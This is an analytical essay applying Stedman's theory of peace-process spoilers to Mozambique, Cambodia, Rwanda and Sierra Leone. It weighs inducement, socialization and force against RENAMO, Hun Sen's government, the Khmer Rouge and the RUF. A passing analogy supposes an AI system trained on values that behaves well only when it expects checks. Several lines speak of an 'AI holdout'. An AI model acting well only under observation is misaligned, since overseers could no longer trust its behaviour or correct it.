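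Rowland was also paying RENAMO, but his payments too depended on its keeping the agreement, so they gave it the same incentive as Ajello's. The condition should therefore probably be that nobody pays the spoiler to keep fighting and that it can't earn the money itself. One would want to know the same about an AI holdout. When several donors are paying, they need to agree on what counts as compliance, or the spoiler can turn from one to another. *Strengths and Weaknesses of ONUMOZ*, a study of the UN mission, describes Ajello as effectively the representative of the entire international community.

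Socialization matters partly because it gives the custodian a reason to refuse a demand. Once everyone has agreed that a party's legitimacy depends on respecting an election, the custodian can treat a request for campaign office money as reasonable but refuse to pay the party to call off a boycott. Without such a standard, the party can use each concession to argue for another.

Stedman thinks that even a limited spoiler will keep obstructing the peace as long as doing so brings rewards. A credible limit on concessions is meant to break this cycle. The cycle is also dangerous for the spoiler, because its opponent may conclude that no concession will ever satisfy it and start treating it as a total spoiler.

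The limit becomes harder to enforce over time. Suppose a custodian has $10 million left to give a spoiler, and the spoiler could get another $1 million by threatening to leave the peace process. If the custodian gives in, the spoiler receives $11 million. If the custodian cuts it off, it receives nothing. A risk-neutral spoiler that cares only about money will make the threat unless it thinks the chance of being cut off is above about 9 percent. When only $2 million is left, that figure rises to about 33 percent.

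A custodian that pays in instalments therefore has to be more convincing as the money runs out. Ajello's position was even worse because the UN was also becoming less willing to leave. Recognition helped Ajello because Dhlakama still had all of it to lose on the eve of the election.

### What happened afterwards

The Angolan government and UNITA made another agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, in 1994, but it did not end the war. Leão argues that UNITA used successive peace processes to rebuild its army, and that this convinced the government that only a military solution would work. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002. Later that year the two sides signed the Luena Memorandum, a ceasefire that reaffirmed the Lusaka Protocol's political commitments and set out a plan for disarming UNITA's forces.

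Savimbi's death fits Stedman's claim that a new leader can change a party. But UNITA had also lost the war, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence that a different leader would have accepted the same terms when UNITA was still strong. According to Leão, diplomats played no part in this final settlement because the government had won.

Mozambique's peace looked secure for much longer. In the December 1999 election, Dhlakama won 47.7 percent of the presidential vote to Chissano's 52.3 percent, the Mail & Guardian reported. RENAMO claimed fraud and demanded a recount, new elections or the right to appoint governors in six provinces. Chissano said that Domingos had also asked the government for a salary of $10,000 a month for Dhlakama and a further $1 million a month. This claim comes only from RENAMO's main rival, but it resembles the demands made to Ajello.

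RENAMO had also kept some of its weapons and fighters. The UK government's *Mozambique case study* says that payments to former soldiers dispersed many thousands of them, but that groups who stayed together received less and less attention. Dhlakama was able to keep an armed militia by calling it a presidential guard. The study adds that growing inequality between regions, especially in central Mozambique, where the opposition was strong, eroded the early gains from peace.

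Fighting between RENAMO and the government resumed in 2013, and the ease with which RENAMO rearmed surprised many observers. Chatham House, a British research institute, traces this partly to choices made during the peace process. The UN had concentrated on turning RENAMO into a political party, breaking up its command structure and scattering its fighters. It gave disarmament a low priority, even though one Mozambican organisation estimates that three to four million weapons were in circulation when the war ended. Ajello later admitted that he had feared forceful disarmament would undermine the peace.

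He may have been right. RENAMO might have walked out in 1993 if the UN had tried to take its guns by force, and then there might have been no election. But avoiding that risk made it easier for RENAMO to fight again later.

Between 2012 and 2016, outside mediators tried and failed to end the violence. In late 2016, President Filipe Nyusi and Dhlakama decided to negotiate directly. Dhlakama died in 2018, and his successor, Ossufo Momade, completed the talks, which led to the Maputo Accord of 2019. GCSP (2024), a security policy centre in Geneva, regards the accord as a success on issues that earlier mediators had failed to resolve.

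RENAMO has since shrunk as a party. Momade received 6 percent of the presidential vote in October 2024, the worst result for a RENAMO candidate, according to Club of Mozambique. In January 2026 former guerrillas, who also complained of unpaid pensions, gave him until mid-year to resign and threatened to "act in another way" if he did not. Asked what this meant, their spokesman suggested calling a meeting of the party's national council.

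Momade was still in charge in October. RTP's *Líder da moçambicana Renamo marca congresso para 2027* (2026) reports that he has put off the party's next congress until the second half of 2027. RENAMO has also expelled António Muchanga, a prominent critic. Momade's opponents have occupied party offices across the country for months. They also accuse the leadership of persecuting and murdering former guerrillas. allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) reports this accusation but does not say whether anyone has confirmed it.

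Mozambique's worst recent political violence has mostly involved other parties. allAfrica's *Élu la tête de son parti, l'opposant numéro un affiche ses ambitions* (June 2026) cites a media investigation into the killing or abduction of dozens of journalists and opposition members since the 2024 election, sometimes with security forces involved. An opposition party that keeps to a peace agreement can still have good reason to feel unsafe.

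Stedman judged success by whether a spoiler had become weaker or stronger relative to its opponents. By that standard, RENAMO's decline proves him right, but the standard seems too narrow because a party can weaken for many reasons other than good management. He also described RENAMO as a "killing machine" that had become a loyal democratic opposition, a judgment that the fighting of the 2010s showed was premature.

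Inducement in Mozambique still helped end a war that had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and nearly two decades passed before serious fighting returned, on a much smaller scale, so it should not be called a failure. But the UN mission left soon after the 1994 election. After that, no custodian released money in return for compliance or set a limit on RENAMO's demands, and Dhlakama still had armed men. Three of Stedman's conditions concern what custodians do, and Mozambique's case suggests that these conditions may have to hold for much longer than two years.

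## Can a greedy spoiler be brought to follow the rules?

Stedman recommends long-term socialization for greedy spoilers, whose demands grow when they can get away with more. The custodian first sets norms of behaviour, such as respecting human rights and accepting election results. It can then use these norms to judge which of the spoiler's demands are legitimate and which of its actions deserve a penalty.

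The strategy has a material and an intellectual component. The material component is a system of rewards and penalties carefully matched to what the party does. For example, a custodian might delay some aid after a minor violation but withdraw recognition after a political murder. The intellectual component is regular persuasion that the norms are worth following. Custodians can try to persuade leaders directly or educate ordinary citizens, who may then demand fair elections and accountable government.

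Stedman prescribes socialization because concessions alone raise a greedy party's demands, and force alone leaves its security needs unmet. The custodian therefore has to meet some of the party's demands and refuse others. It might agree to guard the party's offices but refuse to hand over ministries the party did not win.

A made-up example shows what persuasion could add to rewards and penalties. Suppose a party would gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 40 if punished. If nothing else matters to the party, it will obey if it sees at least a 25 percent chance of punishment. If persuasion has made its leaders reluctant to break the rule, and this reluctance offsets 4 of the gain, a 15 percent chance is enough. But once the custodian leaves, the chance of punishment might fall to 5 percent, an expected loss of only 2. Reluctance would then have to offset the other 8, unless voters or courts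 can punish the party instead.

### The State of Cambodia, 1992 to 1997

The State of Cambodia was the government that Vietnam installed in Phnom Penh in January 1979 after invading the country. Hun Sen led it by the 1990s. The Paris Peace Accords of 1991 left its officials in place but gave a UN mission, headed by the Japanese diplomat Yasushi Akashi, the right to control them until an election. Stedman classes this government as greedy and thinks the UN mostly overlooked it because the Khmer Rouge seemed the more obvious threat.

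Soon after the accords, rioters attacked Khieu Samphan, the Khmer Rouge's nominal leader, when he came to Phnom Penh to open a political office. Stedman says the government instigated the riot. During the UN mission, government police intimidated civic groups and beat and murdered members of the opposition, while government officials ignored or sabotaged UN directives.

The UN mission had the most ambitious human rights mandate ever given to UN peacekeepers but rarely enforced it. Akashi thought that rigorous enforcement would endanger the mission's neutrality and that some of his colleagues' standards were unrealistic for Cambodia. He had the power to replace or move obstructive officials but did not want to use it. He preferred private persuasion, partly because he considered public reprimands unsuited to Asian ways of negotiating. Gerald Porcell, the head of the administration component,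 resigned in February 1993, complaining that the mission lacked the political will to apply the accords.

As the violence worsened in late 1992, Akashi agreed to a special prosecutor's office. It accomplished little, because he and other UN officials came to fear that prosecutions would wreck their relations with the government. In February 1993, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) pressed the mission to limit its human rights work to education and training.

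Akashi had a serious reason for caution, since there would be no election and the war would resume if the government left the peace process. He also feared that hardliners would rebel against Hun Sen if the UN pushed too hard, though his own staff thought Hun Sen was firmly in control. Stedman replies that the government needed the UN too, since an election promised it international legitimacy and support. This is a good point, but he also says the peace process had left the government better placed to fight the Khmer Rouge again. That might have made the government fear a return to war less, and so made its threats more believable.

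In the May 1993 election, the royalist party FUNCINPEC beat the government's Cambodian People's Party despite the intimidation and fraud. Hun Sen claimed the vote was fraudulent, some of his party's officials declared that one region had seceded, and the government organised riots that threatened UN staff. Within 48 hours, Akashi had tried to console Hun Sen, promised to investigate his complaints fully and urged FUNCINPEC's leader, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, to be conciliatory.

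Two weeks of threats and violence led to a power-sharing deal, mediated by Ranariddh's father, Prince Norodom Sihanouk. The losing party received more power and cabinet posts than its vote justified. The UN accepted this because it feared another civil war. Akashi conceded that the deal was "unorthodox by universal democratic principles", but he thought it was wise in practice to combine FUNCINPEC's popularity with the losing party's administrative experience.

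The deal did not hold. By 1996, several experts on Cambodia were warning of a "creeping coup" as Hun Sen's side increased its control of the state. In July 1997 his forces attacked FUNCINPEC, drove Ranariddh into exile and assassinated party officials and democracy advocates. Stedman concludes that the government had used the peace process to win a war it could not win on the battlefield.

### What stronger socialization would have required

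Stedman calls the UN's approach inducement, tacit before the election and explicit after it. He says only a strong socialization effort might have worked, with firm norms of democracy and human rights and systematic rewards and penalties. The mission attempted only part of this.

From December 1992 the UN ran a radio station that explained the mission's work and told Cambodians that their ballots would be secret. Cambodians then voted Hun Sen's governing party into second place. We can't tell how much the radio contributed, but this is roughly how educating citizens is meant to put pressure on leaders. The power-sharing deal then removed much of that pressure, because Hun Sen's party kept a large share of power despite losing. Persuading citizens was of limited use here without a penalty for leaders who ignored them.

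Some penalties would have been hard to impose. Akashi expected the countries that supplied his troops to oppose fighting the Khmer Rouge, and they were unlikely to be keener to fight the government. China and ASEAN had just argued for less enforcement of human rights. But Akashi could have dismissed officials, backed the prosecutor, criticised violations publicly and made recognition of the new government depend on whether it respected the vote, none of which required fighting.

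It is uncertain whether this would have been enough. Hun Sen might have backed down, since he wanted recognition, or he might have gone back to war, as Akashi feared. The UN mission also left in 1993, the year of the election and nearly four years before the attack on FUNCINPEC. A custodian can hardly carry out a long-term strategy if it leaves that early.

### A recommendation without a test

Custodians did not apply sustained socialization to a greedy spoiler in any of Stedman's five cases. They relied on inducement with both of the parties he calls greedy, the State of Cambodia and UNITA in Angola. They used both socialization and inducement with RENAMO, but he classes it as a limited spoiler. He gives threats and force as examples of what the cases leave out. He doesn't mention the lack of sustained socialization of a greedy spoiler, although socialization is the main strategy he recommends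 for that type, one of his three.

The failures in Cambodia and Angola are evidence against using inducement alone with a greedy party. They are much weaker evidence for socialization, since other strategies might also have done better than inducement alone. Stedman's advice on UNITA is a socialization strategy with "a heavy dose of coercion", and if that had worked, it would have been hard to tell whether the socialization or the coercion was responsible.

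One could argue that Mozambique is the missing test of whether a greedy spoiler can be socialized. RENAMO kept asking for more as long as its demands brought rewards, as a greedy spoiler does. If it was greedy, socialization helped keep a greedy party at peace for nearly two decades. But anyone who relabels RENAMO as greedy after seeing the result should be wary of treating the case as confirmation.

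### Rebels who became political parties

Later researchers have studied many more armed groups without classifying them by Stedman's types, but their work bears on whether fighters will accept democratic rules. In *Peace Agreements and the Political Integration of Armed Groups*, Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo (2022) counted 122 non-state armed groups that signed peace agreements in civil wars between 1975 and 2018. Of these, 47 (38.5 percent) became or remained political parties. A group counted as a party only if an identifiable part of it took part in demilitarisation and officially registered as a party.

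Tuncel, Manning and Smith (2022), in *Political Integration and Post-war Elections*, report that most armed opposition groups have the opportunity to form a party after a civil war, and that nearly all those that form one compete in the first general election. In the full brief, published by the Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency for peace and security, they report that 55 percent of former rebel groups formed parties and competed. This is higher than another team's figure of 38.5 percent, probably because the two teams counted different sets of groups.

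Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo also recorded what was in the agreements that each group signed. Their percentages imply the following counts.

| At least one agreement included | Became parties, among groups with this provision | Became parties, among groups without it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit right to act as a party | 23 of 32 (72%) | 24 of 90 (27%) |
| Elections | 35 of 62 (56%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
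| Power-sharing in government | 18 of 39 (46%) | 29 of 83 (35%) |
| Third-party involvement | 37 of 97 (38%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

An explicit right to act as a party is associated with the largest difference, but the provision may not have changed anyone's behaviour, because a group that already plans to run for office is more likely to ask for that right. Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo conclude that such provisions are neither necessary nor sufficient. The last row gives reason not to assume that outside involvement helps, though it combines very different kinds of involvement.

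The data have two further limits as a test of socialization. They cover only non-state groups, which excludes the State of Cambodia because it was a government. They also record whether a group became a party, not whether it then obeyed the rules. RENAMO counts as a success even though it returned to fighting in 2013. So does the Rwandan Patriotic Front, which won power by war in 1994 and never had to accept defeat at the polls. Rebels who end up in opposition are a harder test, and the thesis *From Rebellion to Politics* focuses on them to explain why some groups become viable parties and others do not.

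### Norms or incentives?

A leader who has come to believe in elections will register a party, but so will a leader who only expects to gain from them. Counting parties therefore can't show which component of socialization was effective. The same problem arises with an AI system trained to hold certain values, because it might behave well only when it expects someone to check.

Researchers' explanations mostly concern incentives. In *Bullets for Ballots*, Matanock finds that peace agreements are more likely to succeed if they allow rebels to compete in elections alongside the government. She argues that these elections attract international organisations, which can reward both sides for complying and punish them for cheating. These incentives resemble the material component of socialization, and they could work even if nobody's values changed.

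In her book *Electing Peace*, Matanock suggests that such elections can often be an alternative to military coercion by peacekeepers. The book combines statistics on peace agreements with close studies of Guatemala and El Salvador. If she is right, a custodian may be able to restrain a greedy party without persuading it of anything. But the outsiders have to be willing to use their leverage. In Cambodia, the losing party still gained by threatening violence, despite an election and a large UN mission.

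Söderberg Kovacs and Martínez Lorenzo also find that rebel groups become political parties more often in democracies than in autocracies. They explain this by incentives, since a group has more reason to run for office if it thinks winning votes will bring it influence. Norms could also matter, because voters in a democracy may be quicker to punish a party that returns to violence. The two explanations are then hard to separate, because citizens' beliefs give their leaders an incentive.

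Behaviour after outsiders leave is probably better evidence of whether a party has absorbed the norms. In Cambodia, Hun Sen's forces attacked their coalition partner about four years after the UN mission left, and in Mozambique RENAMO kept armed men and eventually used them. Neither party seems to have absorbed the norms deeply. RENAMO had received much more persuasion and kept the peace for much longer, but two cases are far too few to say whether the persuasion made the difference, especially as RENAMO was also weaker and had fewer ways to pay for a war.

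Some groups accepted party politics only after losing militarily. The Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone signed the Lomé agreement of 1999, which promised it legal recognition, training and a trust fund to help it become a party. It went back to violence and registered as a party only after its opponents had effectively defeated it and most of its leaders were in prison. The data include only one of Stedman's greedy spoilers, UNITA, with the agreement it signed in 2002 after losing the war.

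## When do pressure and force work?

Inducement and socialization work only if the spoiler will eventually settle for less than everything. If it won't, or it keeps breaking its promises, the custodian has to resort to coercion. Stedman distinguishes four forms of coercion.

| Form of coercion | What the custodian does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive diplomacy | Makes a demand and threatens to punish the spoiler if it refuses | NATO's air strikes on the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 |
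| Force to defeat the spoiler | Attacks the spoiler or disarms it against its will | The UN's pursuit of the Somali warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed; India's attempt to disarm Tamil rebels in Sri Lanka |
| Departing train | Carries on with the peace process on a fixed timetable and protects it from the spoiler | The UN's treatment of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia |
| Withdrawal | Threatens to leave unless the parties comply | The UN in Rwanda and, briefly, in Mozambique |

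Custodians in the 1990s seldom threatened punishment or used force. Aideed, like the Bosnian Serbs, is a doubtful example of a spoiler, because he was one only if the agreements Somali factions had signed in Addis Ababa amounted to a real peace process.

### Why threats can fail

A threat works by making the spoiler expect a loss. Stedman thinks coercive diplomacy is unlikely to succeed against a total spoiler, because such a party cares little about losses and will call the custodian's bluff. A failed threat can be worse than none, because if the custodian doesn't carry it out, or can't match the spoiler's response, the spoiler can boast to its followers that it faced down an international force.

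The earlier calculation shows that the effect of a threat depends heavily on the party's attitude to costs. Suppose an all-or-nothing party has an even chance of winning, and fighting is worth 0.4 to it after costs. If the custodian threatens a punishment that would lower that value by 0.6, the party will give in only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the custodian will carry out the threat. A party that ignores costs altogether will fight on even if it is certain it will be punished.

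Force and the departing train can still work against such a party because they reduce its chance of winning, or the damage it can do, even if it doesn't change its mind. Few custodians are willing to fight a total spoiler, so Stedman expects most to need the departing train. These custodians should strengthen the parties that want peace, treat the spoiler's cause as illegitimate, and try to cut off its money and weapons.

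Threatening to withdraw peacekeepers may even help a total spoiler. If the peacekeepers are obstructing it, their departure might raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, which in the same calculation makes the supposed punishment worth an extra 0.2 to the spoiler.

This reasoning applies to a party that is indifferent to losses, but few armed groups are indifferent at every rank. A threat that doesn't sway the leader may still persuade his officers and soldiers to desert.

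### The Khmer Rouge, 1991 to 1998

The Khmer Rouge was responsible for the deaths of nearly 2 million Cambodians during its three years in power. It survived afterwards because it fought well and had China's support and diplomatic recognition from the United States and ASEAN. The United States and others accepted it as a party to the Paris accords because they thought nobody could defeat it militarily and hoped peace would marginalise it.

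At first it cooperated a little. It let some UN civilians into its territory, and Khieu Samphan sat on the Supreme National Council, which represented the warring parties during the transition. But its soldiers often broke the ceasefire, and in February 1992 the group attacked a UN helicopter and wounded a peacekeeper. On 30 May, Akashi and his force commander, General John Sanderson, were travelling with an armed UN convoy when some of the group's soldiers stopped it from entering their territory in western Cambodia, and Akashi turned back.

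In June, all the parties were supposed to gather their troops in camps and disarm. The Khmer Rouge refused, claiming that Vietnamese forces were still in Cambodia and that the UN had not taken control of the Phnom Penh government.

Sanderson's French deputy, General Michel Loridon, wanted a show of strength. He believed it would make the Khmer Rouge comply, and that the UN would lose credibility with every party if it did nothing. He argued that the mission already had the legal authority and did not need a mandate under Chapter 7 of the UN Charter, which allows enforcement without the parties' consent. Human rights groups in Cambodia also called for a tougher approach.

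Akashi and Sanderson opposed using force against the Khmer Rouge. Sanderson saw no difference between threatening the Khmer Rouge and going to war with it, and he thought his troops were not organised to attack anyone. Both men expected the use of force to divide the Core Group, made up of the Security Council's permanent members and interested regional states, and they thought the mission would collapse without the group's support. They also wanted to keep negotiating, partly because Sanderson believed the Khmer Rouge had a moderate wing.

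Akashi also worried about the balance of power. FUNCINPEC and a smaller party, the Khmer People's National Liberation Front, got some of their influence from the Khmer Rouge's presence as a counterweight to the government. If the UN weakened the Khmer Rouge, the government might be tempted to seek outright victory.

Loridon was probably right that the other parties were watching. Hun Sen's government later defied the UN too, with more success. But a show of strength by a force that could not fight would have been a bluff, and total spoilers are the parties most likely to call it. Sanderson's refusal to separate threats from war therefore seems sensible, at least for a mission whose backers would not have supported a war.

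Akashi first tried to find out what the Khmer Rouge wanted. The accords required foreign forces to leave Cambodia, and the Khmer Rouge took this to mean all foreigners, including ethnic Vietnamese civilians. It also demanded that the UN dismantle the government's whole administration. Akashi concluded that meeting the first demand would violate human rights. Meeting the second would have caused chaos that benefited the Khmer Rouge, because the UN did not have the staff to run the country. He refused both, and the Supreme National Council ruled them illegitimate.

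In July 1992, Akashi wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, proposing "patient persuasion" and "sustained pressure". If the Khmer Rouge still refused to comply, he wanted tighter border checkpoints to control the arms and petrol coming into its territory and the gems and logs going out. But he also wanted it to be able to rejoin the peace process at any time, so that its followers would not become a "permanent disgruntled minority". Australia's foreign ministry developed this approach in a policy paper that September, and it became the basis of the international response.

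Sanderson then moved his battalions to where they could contain attacks on the election. He also used soldiers from the other factions to help with security. This was hard to reconcile with a peacekeeper's usual neutrality, but he argued that the UN was protecting a lawful election from anyone who might threaten it, not placing itself between two armies.

Pressure on the Khmer Rouge also required the cooperation of its neighbours and former backers. China had stopped its aid after the accords. Thailand's government was unwilling to control several of its generals, who were trading illegally in the group's timber and gems. Both countries nevertheless accepted a non-binding Security Council resolution on economic sanctions and openly supported the election as it approached. The Khmer Rouge increased its attacks on the UN in March and April 1993, but it never launched an offensive against the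 election, which took place on schedule in May.

The group declined over the next few years. It split in the summer of 1996, and in June 1997 soldiers who wanted to end the war overthrew Pol Pot. By 1998 it had ceased to exist.

Stedman says these events vindicated the UN's strategy. The election is good evidence, because the UN held it on time despite a well-armed party that rejected the process. The later collapse is weaker evidence, because it began three years after the UN left, and the new coalition government had spent that time fighting a Khmer Rouge that no longer received Chinese aid. The strategy probably contributed by giving that government international recognition and separating the Khmer Rouge from FUNCINPEC, its former partner. The soldiers' rebellion suggests that the label "total" fit Pol Pot better than the people who fought for him.

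### What the departing train needs and costs

For the strategy to work, outsiders, including the spoiler's current and former patrons, must broadly agree on whether the spoiler's demands are legitimate and important enough to hold up everyone else. Otherwise the spoiler can hope that a friendly government will delay the process. The custodian also has to convince every party that the process will go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. An election helps because it gives the spoiler a deadline.

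Finally, the custodian has to protect the people and events that the spoiler is likely to attack. This condition is easy to neglect because guarding polling stations takes troops, while announcing a timetable takes few resources. Anyone who proposed proceeding with a settlement without an AI holdout would also have to explain how to protect the parties that joined.

One of the two drawbacks Stedman identifies is that the custodian comes to depend on the parties that joined the peace process. In Cambodia, this dependence made Akashi reluctant to confront Hun Sen, who gained the most from the peace.

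The other drawback is that the remaining parties may be unable to defend themselves once the custodian leaves. The Khmer Rouge was weak but still armed when the UN left in 1993. It never came back to power, but the government that kept it out was also strong enough to attack its own coalition partner in 1997. A custodian that strengthens its allies against one spoiler may therefore help one of those allies become a spoiler later.

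### Rwanda, 1993 to 1994

The Arusha Accords also went ahead without an extremist party, the CDR. The United States and France had wanted to include it, but the mainly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) vetoed any role for it in the new government, arguing that its belief in ethnic superiority violated the spirit of the settlement. The accords gave the RPF half of the officer posts in the new army and 40 percent of the other places. This reassured the RPF, but the CDR objected.

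Excluding the CDR may have been right, but nobody had a plan to protect the accords from it. The UN was wary after its recent experience in Somalia and sent a smaller force than its commander, General Roméo Dallaire, thought necessary. In October 1993, Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi attempted a coup against the country's elected Hutu president. Between 50,000 and 100,000 people died in the violence, including the president. In Rwanda, the coup made moderate Hutu politicians more suspicious of the RPF, and extremists began to call publicly for the extermination of the Tutsi.

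On 11 January 1994, Dallaire reported the informer's warning to UN headquarters. Besides the plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers, the informer had described militias trained for genocide, lists of moderate Hutu to assassinate, and a threat to attack the transitional government as soon as it took office. Dallaire asked for better equipment and for permission to search for hidden weapons. Headquarters ignored the first request and told him to search only alongside local authorities, although the informer had implicated some of them.

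By late March, President Habyarimana had still not installed the transitional government and, urged by the United States, the UN threatened to withdraw. The Clinton administration wanted to show Congress that the UN could say no to troubled missions. On 5 April, the Security Council extended the mission's mandate but warned that it had run out of patience.

The next day, Habyarimana told regional mediators that he would install the government. Assassins killed him that night on his return to Kigali. The Presidential Guard and the CDR then killed almost all the leading Hutu moderates, including the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. The Guard also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been protecting her. Extremist militias began killing Tutsi throughout the country. The UN reduced its force during the genocide, which killed more than 800,000 people.

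Stedman classes Habyarimana as a limited spoiler, which outsiders failed to recognize at the time. The threat that influenced him also encouraged the CDR, because it was a sign that the outside world was not committed to the accords.

Stedman concludes from this case and Mozambique that threatening to withdraw can work only if every party is equally at fault and all the spoilers are limited ones who want the settlement to succeed. Otherwise the threat punishes parties that have kept their promises. It also lets a total spoiler get rid of the peacekeepers by making the agreement fail. To be believed, the custodian must also seem not to care whether the war ends, which is an awkward position for a peacekeeper.

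The genocide cannot have originated with the threat, because extremists were already planning one in January. Stedman seems to infer the threat's effect on the CDR from what the party wanted and what it did next, and he quotes no CDR leader about it. The threat's success with Habyarimana may have done more harm. It pushed him to do what the informer had said would provoke an attack, and the UN had not prepared for one.

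Stedman argues that only a broader strategy might have prevented the catastrophe. The UN would have needed a larger and more active force to protect Habyarimana, the moderate Hutu parties and the RPF. It would also have had to weaken the extremists' ability to attack, and to make credible threats against any use of violence. It is surprising that he recommends threats, given his view that they don't work on total spoilers. Perhaps he thought they could deter some of the officials and soldiers whom the CDR needed to carry out the killing. Nobody can know whether the broader strategy would have been enough.

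### Force in Sierra Leone, 1999 to 2002

Sierra Leone's war ended after Stedman had published his study, and it is a better test of force than any of his five cases. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF), led by the former army corporal Foday Sankoh, invaded the country from Liberia in March 1991. Charles Taylor, a Liberian rebel leader and later president, supplied most of the RUF's first fighters and traded it arms for diamonds. Up to 75,000 people died in the war, according to Mitton's (2018) case study for the UK government, *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*.

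Force had brought the RUF to negotiate once before. In late 1996, Executive Outcomes, a private military company working for the government, destroyed the rebels' headquarters. The RUF signed a peace agreement in Abidjan soon afterwards but insisted that the company leave. The government agreed, which left it with no way to enforce the deal, and the deal collapsed within months.

The 1999 Lomé agreement relied much more on inducement. RUF fighters and rebellious soldiers had attacked Freetown, the capital, that January, and regional governments pressed President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah to negotiate. The agreement offered the RUF an amnesty, government ministries and help becoming a political party. Nigeria released Sankoh from prison, and he received the vice presidency and control of Sierra Leone's diamond mines, according to BlackPast, an online history reference.

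The Peace Accords Matrix entry on the *Lomé Peace Agreement* records that the RUF submitted its choices for the cabinet in November 1999, including the head of a former military junta. But its fighters were reluctant to leave the diamond areas and clashed with the Civil Defence Force, a pro-government militia. A UN force of 6,000 was too weak to secure the places where both sides were meant to disarm.

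In May 2000, the RUF captured 500 of these peacekeepers. Sankoh's bodyguards then shot at protesters outside his home. Sankoh fled but soon ended up in prison. Britain sent troops to evacuate foreigners, and the troops stayed to help defend Freetown and began retraining Sierra Leone's army.

In *Rapid Intervention and Conflict Resolution*, a study for the Australian army's research centre, Iron (2019) reports that Britain never had more than 1,300 personnel ashore and usually had only 300 to 400. He thinks the first operation prevented the fall of Freetown but did not defeat the RUF. That September, British special forces rescued soldiers captured by another armed group, the West Side Boys. Mitton says the raid helped convince many RUF fighters that the war was over, while Iron thinks British observers exaggerate its effect.

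The RUF's behaviour that winter supports Iron's view. In November it signed a ceasefire in Abuja, Nigeria, and mostly observed it inside Sierra Leone. But it disarmed no fighters and handed over no weapons, and it returned only 11 derelict UN armoured vehicles with their guns removed.

Meanwhile, the RUF was attacking Guinea. Prosecution witnesses at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a war crimes court, later claimed that Taylor had ordered this campaign because he accused Guinea's president of supporting Liberian rebels. Guinea struck back with attack helicopters and rocket launchers, and the RUF lost many fighters and experienced commanders. Amnesty International, which Iron cites, reported that the Guinean army made no attempt to limit civilian casualties. Guinea's attacks weakened the RUF, but no UN mission could justify using the same methods.

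In Sierra Leone, the British commander, Brigadier Jonathon Riley, planned a campaign to regain the north and then the diamond fields, to cut the RUF off from its income and its Liberian supplies. The retrained army moved a whole brigade to Kenema, more than 300 kilometres from Freetown, which would have been impossible six months earlier. British forces also listened to the rebels' satellite phones, and paid the RUF's bills when the phones were cut off for non-payment.

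The two sides met again in Abuja in May 2001. This time, the government could credibly threaten to resume the war if the RUF did not leave the north and start disarming. The RUF agreed to do both, and dropped its demands that the new army disband and that the British leave.

Between May 2001 and January 2002, 47,076 fighters disarmed, including 19,183 from the RUF and 27,695 from the Civil Defence Force. UN troops moved into the diamond centre of Koidu by agreement, so the army did not have to fight for it. Kabbah declared the war over in January 2002, and the RUF's candidate won 1.7 percent of the vote in that year's presidential election.

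### Force, patrons and inducement compared

The RUF signed three agreements in less than two years, under increasing pressure.

| | Lomé, July 1999 | Abuja, November 2000 | Abuja, May 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefits for the RUF | Vice presidency, ministries, diamonds and amnesty | A ceasefire and a disarmament programme | The disarmament programme and, soon afterwards, a chance to join the army |
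| Pressure on the RUF | Little after the signing | British troops and an army still in training | Heavy losses in Guinea, a stronger army and sanctions on Liberia |
| What the RUF did | Kept fighting and seized peacekeepers | Stopped fighting in Sierra Leone but kept its weapons | Disarmed |

The RUF got its most generous terms at Lomé and broke them within a year. It disarmed later, when it was much weaker and had less to gain, so the size of the reward can't explain the change. Military pressure is a better explanation, though it didn't come from Britain alone. Iron stresses that Sierra Leoneans did most of the fighting, and that Guinea's attacks and restrictions on the diamond trade also helped.

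Losing a patron probably mattered less than force, but their effects are hard to separate. In March 2001 the UN imposed an arms embargo on Liberia and banned its trade in rough diamonds. Smuggling fell sharply, but Mitton notes that British and Guinean deployments were also disrupting the routes.

Taylor did not abandon the RUF willingly. He stayed in power until 2003 and allegedly advised Issa Sesay, the group's interim leader, not to disarm. The RUF disarmed anyway, probably because Taylor could no longer help it much. He may also have done the group more harm than good by sending it into Guinea.

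Inducement explains how the fighters gave up better than it explains why the RUF agreed to give up. Many fighters were hungry and exhausted after years of war. They could hand in their weapons to UN troops instead of surrendering to government militias they feared, and they had been told to expect training or schooling. Another 2,349 former fighters from both sides joined the new army, about 65 percent from the RUF. The UN preferred conciliation while Britain and the government favoured force, which some observers criticised as poor coordination. Mitton thinks the two approaches worked well together, because fighters who feared destruction by the government had somewhere safer to go.

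A change of leader helped as well. With Sankoh in prison, West African governments backed Sesay in August 2000 on condition that he pursue disarmament. Sesay said the UN's force commander had assured him of protection from arrest. He did pursue disarmament, and the Special Court later convicted him of war crimes. The conviction may have been just, but it could make future rebel commanders less willing to trust such an assurance.

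The case supports using force against a greedy spoiler more clearly than against a total one. The RUF made promises when it was losing and broke them when the pressure eased, as Stedman expects a greedy party to do. Sankoh had been in prison for a year when the RUF agreed to disarm, which weakens the alternative reading that he was a total spoiler and the group changed type once he was gone.

The pressure also lasted much longer than it had after the Abidjan agreement. Britain gave Sierra Leone a ten-year security guarantee and kept a military training team there until 2013. The RUF had disappeared long before then. Its party had disbanded by the 2007 election, and few former RUF fighters wanted to go back to war.

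## How can outsiders tell which type they face?

Each of Stedman's strategies can do harm when a custodian uses it on the wrong type of spoiler, so the custodian has to work out what the party really wants. Stedman calls the difficulty of doing this the "fog of peace making".

### One act, several motives

A party that signs a peace agreement and then refuses to disarm may be any of three types, which all behave in much the same way before the election that follows. It may want peace but keep some troops because it is afraid to trust its enemy with its safety. It may be greedy and expect an army to help it win the election, or to get it better terms if it loses. Or it may have total aims and have signed because the agreement looked like an easy way to power, in which case it will go back to war if it loses the vote.

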